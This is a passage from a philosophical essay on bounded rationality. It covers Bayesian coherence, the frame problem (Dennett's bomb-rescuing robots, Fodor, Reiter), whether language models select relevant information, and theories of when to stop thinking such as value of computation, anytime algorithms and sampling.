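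*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) uses the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π as an example. If we know only that the digit is odd, it seems sensible to give 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 a probability of one fifth each, but a coherent agent cannot do that, because only one answer is mathematically possible. Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who must bet on a remote digit of π can comply with his theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

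The same difficulty arises in Bayes' rule, which uses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis. That probability is a mathematical fact, but computing it can be intractable, as it is for the regulator with only two hypotheses about a drug. An agent can therefore be incoherent even if it considers every hypothesis.

Also in 1967, Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the standard. He counted something as possible for a person unless that person knows it to be false. A person can therefore be uncertain about the digits of π until they calculate them, and finishing a calculation changes their probabilities much as an observation does. Haim Gaifman developed a formal version in 2004, in which an agent assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences and has to treat two of them as equivalent only if it can prove the equivalence with the resources it has.

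MacFie takes a related approach, fixing a computing budget and looking for the method that gives the best-scoring probabilities within it. He notes that methods can only be compared over a range of mathematical questions, because the best method for a single question is a program that prints the right answer. How well a limited reasoner can do depends heavily on the range. If a method has to do well on the hardest question of each size, nothing beats always answering "one half" unless the agent can solve the problems exactly. If the questions are a fair sample of the ones that come up, a limited reasoner can do much better.

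### A standard that nobody meets

Many philosophers reject an assumption behind the replies so far, that an agent must be able to follow a norm of rationality. On their view, a norm can apply to an agent who can't follow it, just as a guess that the $10^{100}$th digit of π is 7 is right or wrong even if nobody ever finds out which. David Christensen, who defends this view, compares rationality with morality. No human is morally perfect, but few people take that as an objection to moral standards.

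Ideals also let us say that one failure is worse than another. A common scoring rule for probabilities adds up the squares of the errors, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 scores $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$, whatever the weather. Someone who gives both 0.8 scores 0.68, and someone who gives both 0.5 scores 0.50. All three are ignorant about the weather, but the second is furthest from coherence and scores worst. MacFie explains that this is an instance of a general result. For a wide class of scoring rules, an agent is open to a sure loss exactly when some other set of probabilities would score better in every case.

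It doesn't follow that a limited agent should obey as much of premise 1 as it can. Take the toy programs from the example of Solomonoff's mixture. After the agent has seen 0101, the probability that the next digit is 0 is 5/7, or about 0.71, under the full mixture. An agent that considers only programs A and B puts it at 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose the agent adds D, which is as long as B and fits the data equally well. It now obeys more of premise 1, but its answer becomes 5/6, or about 0.83, which is further from the ideal. Economists call this the problem of the second best. When an agent can't meet every condition of an ideal, meeting one more may make things worse.

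Alvin Plantinga, in *Bayesian Coherentism and Rationality*, asks what Bayesians mean by "rationality" when they say coherence is necessary for it. We can ask the objector the same question. Premise 1 is plausible if "rationality" describes an ideal, but if it describes what an agent ought to do, the premise conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

### Whether "ought implies can" decides the matter

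Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, argues that the limits of computation restrict what a moral theory can reasonably require of anyone. His introductory example is a salad bar with thirty ingredients, which make more than a billion different salads. A customer who imagined one salad a second to find the best would need 34 years. A customer who picks each ingredient that tastes good by itself finishes quickly but may combine ingredients that clash, such as pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes. Stenseke finds the same choice between the best and the feasible throughout ethics and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

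Millgram thinks this kind of argument proves too much. Suppose John fails a mathematics exam because he has a block about the subject and can't think when he is hungry. A sufficiently detailed model of his mind would show that he was never going to pass. If inability is an excuse, his muddled working was rational for him, and by the same reasoning everything anybody does is rational.

Millgram also doubts that the answer is to excuse only what is too hard for human beings in general, because nearly everyone makes certain mistakes that we still count as mistakes. He imagines a society in which people live alongside other species, some a little cleverer and some a little less clever, and asks whose abilities would set the standard. He thinks the line between excusable and inexcusable failures falls in different places for different purposes. For example, a teacher excuses a school pupil for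 failing a problem meant for undergraduates, and three months later blames the same person, no cleverer than before, for failing it at college.

Premise 1 still fails as an instruction. It is uncertain where to draw the line between what an agent can and can't do, but exactly weighing all computable hypotheses is impossible wherever the line is drawn, because no program can do it on any hardware. Millgram, however, points out a limit to "ought implies can". Telling people who can't think clearly to try is useless, but that doesn't make their unclear thinking rational. The principle applies to things an agent might attempt, and it doesn't rule out a standard that only measures how good the result is.

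### Kinney's argument about longtermism

David Kinney has used the computational difficulty of inference to argue against *longtermism*, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. He attributes to its defenders the maxim that if an event might occur and would be bad enough, we ought to take costly steps against it now. Since there is no reason to take such steps against an event that can't occur, we have to know whether a given catastrophe has any chance of happening before we can apply the maxim.

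Cooper's theorem implies that, if P and NP differ, no efficient method can answer that question for every Bayesian network. Kinney adds that restricting the question to catastrophes doesn't help, because an event's position in a network doesn't show how bad the event would be. He concludes that the maxim may be unable to guide action.

Readers of the argument objected to the word "every". One asked why it matters that the problem is hard across all networks, when a person making a decision has one network and one question. Another pointed out that forecasters must be using tractable networks, or they would have no probabilities to report, and said the important question is whether those networks make decent predictions. Kinney answered that the probability a forecaster reports may well not cohere with the forecaster's other beliefs.

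Others suggested avoiding the question of zero by giving every event a positive probability. Kinney replied that a large enough harm would then justify spending heavily against any risk, however remote. One could ignore risks below some threshold, but he argued that checking whether a probability exceeds a threshold is also NP-hard. Simulation can help, at least before there is evidence to take into account (Dagum and Luby's theorem applies after that), but it is slow to reach the precision that remote risks need. If it takes a minute to estimate a probability to within 0.05, it takes about 174 days to get within 0.0001.

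The commenters have the stronger argument about the theorem. Kinney requires a generally useful maxim to give an efficient answer in every case, and very few maxims would meet that requirement. "Take the shortest route" would fail, although it worked well enough for Helsgaun when he looked for a tour of Sweden. Another commenter noted that saving a drowning child would also fail if you do it because it has the best consequences overall.

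Still, the claim that a decision needs only one network assumes that somebody has picked a suitable one. Savage had no rule for doing that, and nobody has one now. A network may be easy to compute with only because it leaves out the catastrophe. Kinney has a stronger argument here. He accepts forecasts of dangerous climate change because they come from models that scientists have tested against data, and he sees nothing comparable behind forecasts of catastrophe from AI. This objection is about evidence, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

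Kinney's principle doesn't support the five-step objection. If a rule that requires intractable inference can't guide action, then neither can premise 1, because weighing every computable hypothesis is even harder. Designers would have no reason to build premise 1 into a machine, and a machine without it wouldn't necessarily stall.

### The sense of "rational" that premise 5 needs

Premise 1 is therefore true, or close to true, of an ideal reasoner. But everyone who has ever lived is irrational by that standard, including people who have started wars or cured diseases, so we can infer almost nothing about what a machine can do from its being irrational in this sense.

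Premise 5 requires a sense of "irrational" that implies incompetence, and Cherniak's minimal rationality provides one. An agent below his minimum would draw hardly any useful conclusions from what it knew, and it would be reasonable to expect little planned harm from it. But leaving hypotheses out doesn't put an agent below the minimum, because every agent above it leaves some out too. By I. J. Good's "Type II" standard, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking, an agent may even be irrational if it considers them all.

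The number of hypotheses an agent skips is a poor measure of how far it is from the ideal. The agent with programs A and B was closer to the ideal than the one with A, B and D, and the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained matched the best possible predictions without going through any list of trees. So the objector can't conclude that a machine is very far from the ideal, and therefore very incompetent, just because it skips nearly all the hypotheses.

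## The frame problem: ignoring what has not been examined

The objector can grant that every agent leaves hypotheses out and still ask how an agent could do so reasonably. Skipping hypotheses at random is reckless, because the plan may end in disaster if one of them is true. To have a good reason for skipping a hypothesis, the agent seems to need to know that the hypothesis makes no difference, and it is hard to see how the agent could know that without examining it. This suggests a better version of premise 1, on which an agent may ignore a hypothesis only if it has found out that the hypothesis is irrelevant. If the agent can find that out only by examining the hypothesis, it still has to examine every hypothesis, even if it then dismisses most of them.

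Philosophers discuss this difficulty as the *frame problem*, a name they borrowed from AI research.

### Three robots and a bomb

*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett 1984) tells a story about robots that have to rescue a spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon but does not infer that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb with it.

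The designers build the next robot, R1D1, to work out the side effects of its plans. It has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. Its successor, R2D1, has a method for telling relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. When the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant, and it is still sitting outside the room when the bomb goes off.

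R2D1 follows the repaired premise exactly. It ignores a consequence only after deriving and classifying it, so its filter adds to its work. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, who describes the same problem in programs that reason by logic. Each new axiom permits new conclusions and removes none, so axioms about relevance leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add more theorems about how irrelevant they are. Dennett concludes that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

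R1D1 would have failed even with better probabilities. Dennett imagines that it has perfect ones: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.5 that the door opens inwards, 0.999996 that there are no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the one about the bomb among all the others before time runs out. An agent could therefore finish its Bayesian updating with every posterior exact and still fail to use the one that matters.

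### The part that logicians solved

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who named the frame problem in 1969, meant something narrower by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden, but in classical logic only the position follows, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move.

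One can add *frame axioms*, which state that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, this takes almost $M\times N$ axioms. A modest program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 of them.

It would be better to have a single default rule that a property stays as it was unless something is known to change it. The rule has to allow for exceptions that nobody has thought of yet, such as moving the object into a pot of paint, so learning of an exception must be able to cancel an earlier conclusion. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which new information can do so.

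Early solutions to the frame problem had embarrassing failures. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. A logic that only minimizes unexplained changes doesn't settle whether Fred dies or the gun unloads itself during the wait, since each outcome contains one departure from the default that nothing changes. Later systems avoid this, including Raymond Reiter's, which uses one formula per property. Each formula lists the actions that change the property and states that no others do, so 1,000 formulas replace nearly 100,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is "more-or-less solved".

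The solution to the frame problem already weakens the repaired premise, because an agent can sometimes know that something is irrelevant without examining it. A formula of Reiter's kind for the colour of the walls implies that any action it doesn't list leaves the colour unchanged, so a program can know that pulling a wagon is irrelevant to the walls without treating that as a separate question. Similarly, the graph of the Bayesian network about the closed school lets an agent that knows about the ice and the pipe ignore the frost without finding out whether there was one.

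However, such knowledge is only as good as the list behind it. If a programmer forgets to include that a moving wagon carries its load, the robot will repeat R1's mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised another worry, about which properties the robot uses to describe the world. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. The default rule works only with a sensible choice of properties, much as description length depends on the choice of programming language.

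### Fodor's argument

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the philosophical frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It needs to notice that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but the bare patch of shelf if it is cleaning the cupboard. Programmers could write separate rules for each context, but to recognise the context, the robot would first have to pick out the relevant features of the scene. Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to an infinite regress.

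Fodor turned the frame problem into an argument about the limits of computation. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he contrasts thinking with reflexes. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that the friend would never hurt you. The reflex is *encapsulated*, meaning it has no access to most of what you believe. Higher thought can draw on any belief, and Fodor compares it to scientific discovery, in which the decisive evidence may come from an unexpected field.

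*Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) sets out the two properties of thought that Fodor thought a computer could not handle. Thought is *isotropic*, because any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. It is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because it responds to some qualities of a whole system of beliefs.

Simplicity is Fodor's main example. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there. A classical computer responds only to the form of symbols, and the symbols for "no wind tomorrow" have the same form in both plans. Fodor concluded that no operation on those symbols could track how much the belief complicates a plan. If he were right, this would be a problem for the objector's argument as well as for computers, because a machine that couldn't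 assess simplicity couldn't tell which hypotheses premise 1 requires it to consider.

Ludwig and Schneider reply that the same contribution can have different results. A gram of matter added to the Moon barely changes its size, but a gram added to a star on the brink of collapse may have an enormous effect. Fodor accepts this kind of explanation elsewhere. Adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text changes an odd word count to an even one and an even count to an odd one, although the sentence contributes three words each time.

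File compression is a more everyday example. If you add a second copy of a chapter to a book, a good compression program produces a file that is hardly any longer, whereas a new chapter adds thousands of bytes. The increase roughly measures how much the addition complicates the whole, and the program uses only the characters to produce it.

Simplicity can be a matter of form and still take a long time to assess. Ludwig and Schneider therefore separate Fodor's argument about simplicity, which they reject, from the problem of how a machine could pick out the relevant facts without searching nearly all of its database. They treat that problem as an unsolved empirical puzzle that has not been proved insoluble. The objector can rely on slowness alone, without Fodor's argument about simplicity.

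### Retrieval without a verdict

A system can have access to a large store of information without examining every item in it. A search engine, for example, can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", out of billions, in a fraction of a second. It uses a prepared index that lists the pages containing each word, so it only has to compare two lists. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an index doesn't explain how a thinker would come to look up those two words.

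That question is hard only if something has to decide what to look up. In a memory that works by association, the scene serves as the query. The sight of a loaded wagon brings back memories of earlier loads that slid or fell, and the agent never has to decide that loads are relevant or that elephants aren't. This also stops Dreyfus's regress, because a system that responds to a scene needs no earlier judgement about how to respond, just as blinking needs none. The remaining question is how well the associations work, and they worked badly for the microbiologists who missed penicillin.

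Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a design along these lines in 2005. Many specialised processes run in parallel, and each monitors for information relevant to its own subject. A shared workspace combines the useful contributions, and no central process has to survey everything. Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, also hopes to "divide and conquer" with a mind made of many specialised parts. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents such a model, not that he has worked one out.

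### Whether people meet the standard

In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), Pinker complains that Fodor credits ordinary minds with what the scientific community achieved over thousands of years. Specialists may take generations to notice a link between distant fields, and one person's common sense does nothing comparable. If Pinker is right, the gap between people and computers that Fodor wants to explain may not exist. Dietrich and Fields, in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (1995), likewise find that Fodor's position commits him to ideal rationality.

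Dennett illustrates ordinary thinking with people moving a piano. They talk through the whole job, even walk the route, and then get stuck on an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suggests that they avoid worse trouble partly by remembering stories about other people's blunders and partly by checking their progress often.

Fodor replied that people may fall short of the ideal, but they do ignore most of what they know and often ignore the right things, and pointing out their mistakes doesn't explain how they decide what to ignore. This is a fair point about psychology, but it doesn't help the objector, who claims that nothing can select what is relevant without examining everything. People are a counterexample to that claim whether or not anyone can explain how they do it. The objector could insist that brains select by some means that no computer can copy, but then the argument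 would depend on a theory of the brain and no longer on the number of hypotheses.

### What language models add

Language models learn to pick out what is relevant, without rules about relevance. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) by several lists of numbers, including a *query* $q$ and a *key* $k$, each of length $d$. At position $i$ in a text, it gives the token at position $j$ the weight

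$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

and mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. The exponent is a score for how well the key matches the query. Suppose there are three tokens with scores of 4, 1 and 0. The best match gets about 94 per cent of the weight. If the text contains another thousand tokens with a score of 0, its share falls to about 5 per cent, so a pile of irrelevant material can drown the one thing that matters. With a score of 12 instead of 4, it would still get more than 99 per cent. Training adjusts how the model computes queries and keys, and so how sharply it separates the tokens that help it predict from those that don't.

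In its basic form, this mechanism processes every token in the text so far, but each token requires only a short calculation, and the hardware does huge numbers of these at once. The model doesn't search its training data. What it learned from that data is spread across its internal settings, and processing a token takes about as long whether those settings encode a thousand facts or a billion. According to Pinker, Fodor considered a computer that would respond to global properties by taking in its whole stock of knowledge at once, but thought the amount it would have to take in was implausibly large. A large neural network comes fairly close to being such a computer.

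Philosophers haven't agreed whether this settles the matter. In 2026 Thomas Icard gave a talk at Stanford Law School titled "Do language models solve the frame problem?" Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, thinks language models "have either solved or made irrelevant" the problem. He asked GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would probably move towards the low side and might fall off, unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. R1 missed this kind of side effect, and GPT-4 identified it without first working through irrelevant facts such as the colour of the walls.

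Rothschild's explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. The sentence "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million. Predicting what comes next is much easier with the sentence because there are far fewer possibilities.

But whoever wrote the sentence had already done part of the ignoring. Mentioning a roll and a short table leg selects the two facts that matter, whereas Dennett's robots had to find theirs in a room. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) has the same limitation, because it puts the frame problem to 13 models as a written prompt. A better test is a long document or a large body of program code in which nobody has marked the lines that matter.

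Other papers deny that the models have overcome the frame problem. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that they face a "prediction frame problem", because they depend on their training data and can't keep learning from new uses of language. That is a real limitation, but a model can use new information in its input, and being out of date is different from being unable to select what is relevant. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) holds that neither symbolic nor statistical AI can escape the frame problem. It offers little argument, but it compares the problem to the trouble models have with cases outside the range of their training data. This worry is more serious, because a learned sense of relevance may fail when a situation only looks like familiar ones.

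Language models refute the claim that the objector's argument depends on, which is that a machine has to derive each irrelevant consequence before it can ignore it. They don't refute every form of the philosophical problem.

### A filter without a guarantee

Suppose a fourth robot knows a million facts and can examine 1,000 of them a second, and the bomb will go off in ten minutes. Examining every fact takes nearly 17 minutes, so a robot that does so loses the battery every time. If a filter selects 1,000 facts for the robot to examine, and includes the one about the bomb 95 per cent of the time, the robot decides in a second and saves the battery in 95 cases out of 100. If it also looks back as it pulls, and catches nine in ten of the remaining errors in time, it fails once in 200 attempts.

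The 95 per cent figure usually comes from the filter's past performance, which is weak evidence about new kinds of situations. Dennett raises this objection to programs that relied on *scripts*, stored descriptions of typical situations. The programs did well until events departed from the script, and then they carried on like insects stuck in a routine. A designer had to add a provision for each new case.

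No filter can rule out such failures altogether. A filter that discards a fact without examining it would have discarded it whatever its content. Unless the agent's other knowledge shows that the fact can't matter, the fact could be decisive without the agent being able to tell. General knowledge can rule that out, as Reiter's formulas do, but only if the knowledge is right and complete.

McCarthy used an old puzzle to show how far this is from everyday reasoning. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver proposes using a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When the questioner rules out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Shown the intended answer, the solver objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. The questioner can rule out each possibility once the solver raises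 it, but nobody could rule them all out beforehand.

The repaired premise is therefore right if the objector is asking for proof that nothing important has been left out. An agent can rarely have such proof, but neither can a person getting into a boat, and the robot that waits for it loses its battery. A more careful robot could widen its filter or look for longer, but either would use up some of its ten minutes, and so would working out how much longer to look. Fodor called the frame problem Hamlet's problem, "when to stop thinking".

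## Deciding when to stop thinking

Step 4 of the objection assumes that a rational agent finishes weighing its hypotheses before it acts, which would be reasonable if thinking took no time or computation. Since the 1950s, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed theories of rational choice that account for the time and computation thinking takes.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate, so they can't search for the best option in every decision. He suggested that they *satisfice* instead, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it.

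Suppose somebody is looking for a flat. Flats score anything from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and each viewing takes time and bus fares worth 2 points. If the best flat so far scores $a$, one more viewing improves on it by $(100-a)^2/200$ points on average. At a score of 80 this is 2 points, so the right policy is to take the first flat that scores 80 or more. That takes five viewings on average and finds a flat that scores about 90. Holding out for a 99 would take about 100 viewings, with time and fares worth 200 points. The number of flats in the city doesn't matter, as long as there are plenty.

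Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that Simon's idea describes many real policies well, and that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems. But the idea gave no general account of how a limited agent should think.

The statistician I. J. Good offered a more general standard, *Type II rationality*, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". He called ordinary maximising of expected utility Type I rationality. A Type II agent will leave a hypothesis unexamined if the likely gain from examining it doesn't justify the time and computation required. Premise 1 forbids this, so it can only be a rule for Type I agents, whose thinking takes no time or computation.

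### What a computation is worth

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's standard into a procedure that a program can follow. Let $b$ stand for the agent's present beliefs. A computation $c$ would change them to some new beliefs $b'$, which the agent can't foresee but can assign probabilities to. The *value of computation* is

$$VOC(c)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a EU(a\mid b')\Big]-\max_a EU(a\mid b)-\text{cost}(c).$$

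The first term is how well the agent can expect to do if it computes and then chooses. The second is how well it can expect to do if it chooses now. The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the value of each computation the agent could carry out next.
2. If the highest value is positive, carry out that computation, update the beliefs and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, stop and take the action that looks best.

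Under this rule, a computation has no value if none of its possible results would change the agent's choice, even if they would make the agent much more certain.

Suppose a game-playing program must choose between two moves. Move A wins half the time. The program has no information about move B, so it treats every win rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives B an expected win rate of 0.5 as well. The program can simulate a game that begins with B, but running the simulation is as bad as a 0.01 drop in its chance of winning. If the simulated game is a win, the estimate for B rises to 2/3 and the program will choose B. If it is a loss, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the program will choose A. On average, its chance of winning becomes $\frac12\times\frac23+\frac12\times\frac12$, or about 0.583. The value of the simulation is about 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.073, so the program should run it.

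If the simulated game was a loss, one more simulation can raise the estimate for B to 1/2 at most. That is no better than A, so the simulation can't usefully change the program's choice, and under the rule the program stops. This is a mistake, because two wins in a row would raise the estimate to 3/5, and the chance of that is 1/6. A program that ran a second simulation, and a third if the second was a win, would on average gain about 0.017 from better choices and lose about 0.013 by running the simulations.

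The rule fails here because it looks only one computation ahead, and changing a decision often takes more than one. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that whenever this rule recommends more thinking, so does the best possible policy, which means the rule can err only by stopping too early.

They also prove that, on average, the total cost of the best policy's computations is never more than the expected gain from choosing with perfect information. In the example, knowing B's true win rate would raise the program's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.625, a gain of 0.125. At a cost of 0.01 per simulation, the best policy therefore runs at most 12.5 simulations on average. In this problem it also never runs more than 22, but other problems have no fixed maximum. If the program knew that B's win rate was either 1/3 or 2/3, then at a low enough cost per simulation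 the best policy would continue for as long as wins and losses stayed nearly equal. The chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of simulations, and the policy eventually stops with probability one.

These results contradict step 4 for any agent that takes into account the resources its thinking uses. However many hypotheses there are, such an agent doesn't on average use more resources on a decision than the decision is worth.

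The short-sighted rule can work well in practice despite its flaw. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but the winner examined significantly fewer.

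### Answers that improve with time

An agent can stop early only if it already has an answer to act on, and many algorithms produce nothing until they finish. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) blamed this partly on complexity theory's focus on how long algorithms take to finish. In urgent situations, it is more useful to know how good an answer an algorithm can give in the time available.

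An *anytime algorithm* can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. Examples include MC-AIXI's search and estimating a probability from simulated winter mornings, where each extra morning makes the estimate a little more precise.

Horvitz's main example is a computer in an intensive-care unit that has to decide whether to treat a patient with breathing trouble. Its estimate of the probability of the illness gets more precise as it computes, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. Multiplying the value of the answer by a discount for delay gives a curve that rises and then falls. The computer should act at the peak, even though more computation would still improve its estimate.

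The computer may also have a choice of methods. Suppose, for example, that after $t$ seconds a simulation gives an answer of quality $1-e^{-t/10}$ and a simplified model gives one of quality $0.6(1-e^{-t/2})$, while a stored rule immediately gives one of quality 0.3. Delay reduces the value of any answer to its quality times $e^{-t/T}$, where $T$ is smaller in more urgent cases. The table shows the highest value each method can reach, and when.

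| Urgency | Simulation | Simplified model | Stored rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ = 60 seconds | 0.62 after 19 seconds | 0.52 after 7 seconds | 0.30 at once |
| $T$ = 15 seconds | 0.33 after 9 seconds | 0.40 after 4 seconds | 0.30 at once |
| $T$ = 5 seconds | 0.15 after 4 seconds | 0.26 after 2.5 seconds | 0.30 at once |

The best method changes as the patient gets worse. The simplified model is a kind of truncation, because it leaves out some of the dependencies in the full model, but it is the rational choice in the middle row. Horvitz wrote that limits on resources "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics".

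### How many samples are enough

Estimating an action's utility to within 0.05 can take about 1,060 samples from the posterior, by the bound described earlier. But an agent choosing between two actions only needs to know which is better, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of either.

Suppose one of two options is right, and the agent's evidence gives the left one a 70 per cent chance of being right. The agent can't compute that figure directly, so it draws $k$ samples from the posterior and follows the majority. Each sample favours the left option with probability 0.7. If $q$ is the probability that the majority favours the left option, the agent is right with probability $0.7q+0.3(1-q)$. With one sample, $q$ is 0.7 and the agent is right 58 per cent of the time. An agent that computed the posterior exactly would be right 70 per cent of the time.

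Suppose also that the agent faces many such choices, that acting takes one unit of time, and that it wants as many right answers per unit of time as possible.

| Samples | Chance of being right | Right answers per unit of time, at 0.1 a sample | At 0.01 a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.527 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.472 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.423 | 0.605 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.382 | 0.607 |
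| 9 | 0.66 | 0.348 | 0.606 |

If each sample takes 0.1 units of time, the agent does best to act after one sample, and if samples are ten times faster, after seven. An agent that took 1,060 samples would be right 70 per cent of the time, but even at the faster speed it would get only 0.06 right answers per unit of time, a tenth of what it would get with seven samples.

The best number of samples also depends on the penalty for mistakes. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, guessing earns nothing on average, and the best number rises from one to five when each sample reduces the payoff by 0.1.

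This example follows *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), which did the calculation for an agent that doesn't know in advance how clear-cut its choices will be. It treated every probability from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely. When a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, one sample was best as long as acting took less than about ten times as long as sampling. Policies that stop as soon as one option is far enough ahead used about the same number of samples. Choices among more options justified more samples, and the best number reached 75 with 32 options and very quick sampling.

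Vul and colleagues suggest that this explains a puzzle about people. When researchers ask how long a cake will bake in total, given that it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the typical answer is close to what a perfect Bayesian would say. But individual answers vary as if each person had considered only one or a few possibilities. Vul and colleagues also examined 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. People seemed to use more samples when more money depended on a choice, with a correlation of 0.61. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many other ways and the number of samples is inferred from people's choices.

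Two problems with sampling described earlier also apply here. Exact samples from the posterior can be hard to draw, and a small sample can miss a rare disaster. The calculation leaves out the second problem because it treats every mistake as equally bad. Vul and colleagues illustrate that problem with Russian roulette. Someone who imagines a single outcome of pulling the trigger will, five times out of six, imagine surviving, and may conclude that the game is safe. Vul and colleagues, too, suggest oversampling the high-stakes outcomes, and *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people's tendency to dwell on extreme events may be a rational use of limited time.

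### Choosing a program

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) contrasts two ways to account for computation in decision theory. One subtracts from the agent's utility for each computation, while the other subtracts nothing but limits the agent to a machine with a fixed number of internal states.

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass count the effort of thinking against the agent's utility. The agent chooses a program instead of an action, and its utility depends on what the program does and how complex it is. Complexity may mean running time, memory or even how hard the program is to find. In one of their examples, someone without a computer wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and receives $1 for passing. If half of the numbers are prime and testing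 one by hand would take a week, the rational choice is a program that passes.

Their approach also explains why people pay for information that standard theory treats as worthless. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination is a string of 40 zeros and ones. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so by the usual definition they have no value as information. But at one try a second, knowing them reduces the longest possible search from almost 35,000 years to 12 days.

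Habits that look bad can be rational once the effort of thinking is counted. Suppose an agent has to guess a yes-or-no fact from a series of reports, each of which is right 70 per cent of the time. It scores 1 point for a correct guess and loses 0.02 points for each report it reads. Its guess is right 70 per cent of the time with one report, 78 per cent with three, 84 per cent with five and 87 per cent with seven. Going from five reports to seven loses it 0.04 points and raises its expected score from guessing by slightly less than that. An agent that has to fix the number in advance should therefore read five and ignore the rest, even if there are a hundred more. Halpern and Pass use this kind of reasoning to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions, and why two people who hear the same evidence can end up with opposite convictions.

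This result is both useful and awkward for an opponent of premise 1. Stopping was the right choice on average, but the unread reports might all have contradicted the first five.

### Thinking about how long to think

Estimating the value of a computation takes computation too, so an agent that works out how long to think must also decide how long to spend working that out, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass acknowledge a version of this problem in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014). In their theory, the agent uses probabilities to compare programs, but calculating those probabilities may also take a lot of computation.

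This regress could bring back step 4. If the agent had to think beforehand about how long each stretch of thinking should last, it could never begin, no matter how few hypotheses it had.

An endless series of decisions about how long to think can take a finite amount of time. If deciding how long to think took a tenth as long as the thinking, and each further decision took a tenth as long as the one before it, the whole series would add only 11 per cent to the thinking time. But there is no guarantee that the higher levels are quicker. Russell and Subramanian's main criticism of Type II rationality as a goal for designers is that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than the decision it is supposed to help with.

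A better answer is that an agent can follow a stopping policy without first deliberating about it. The flat hunter with an aspiration level of 80 doesn't reconsider the number at every viewing. Horvitz took the same view of the regress in 1987, writing that experience or rules of thumb would have to limit this higher-level thinking. An agent may also learn the policy by trying different amounts of thought and adjusting according to the results.

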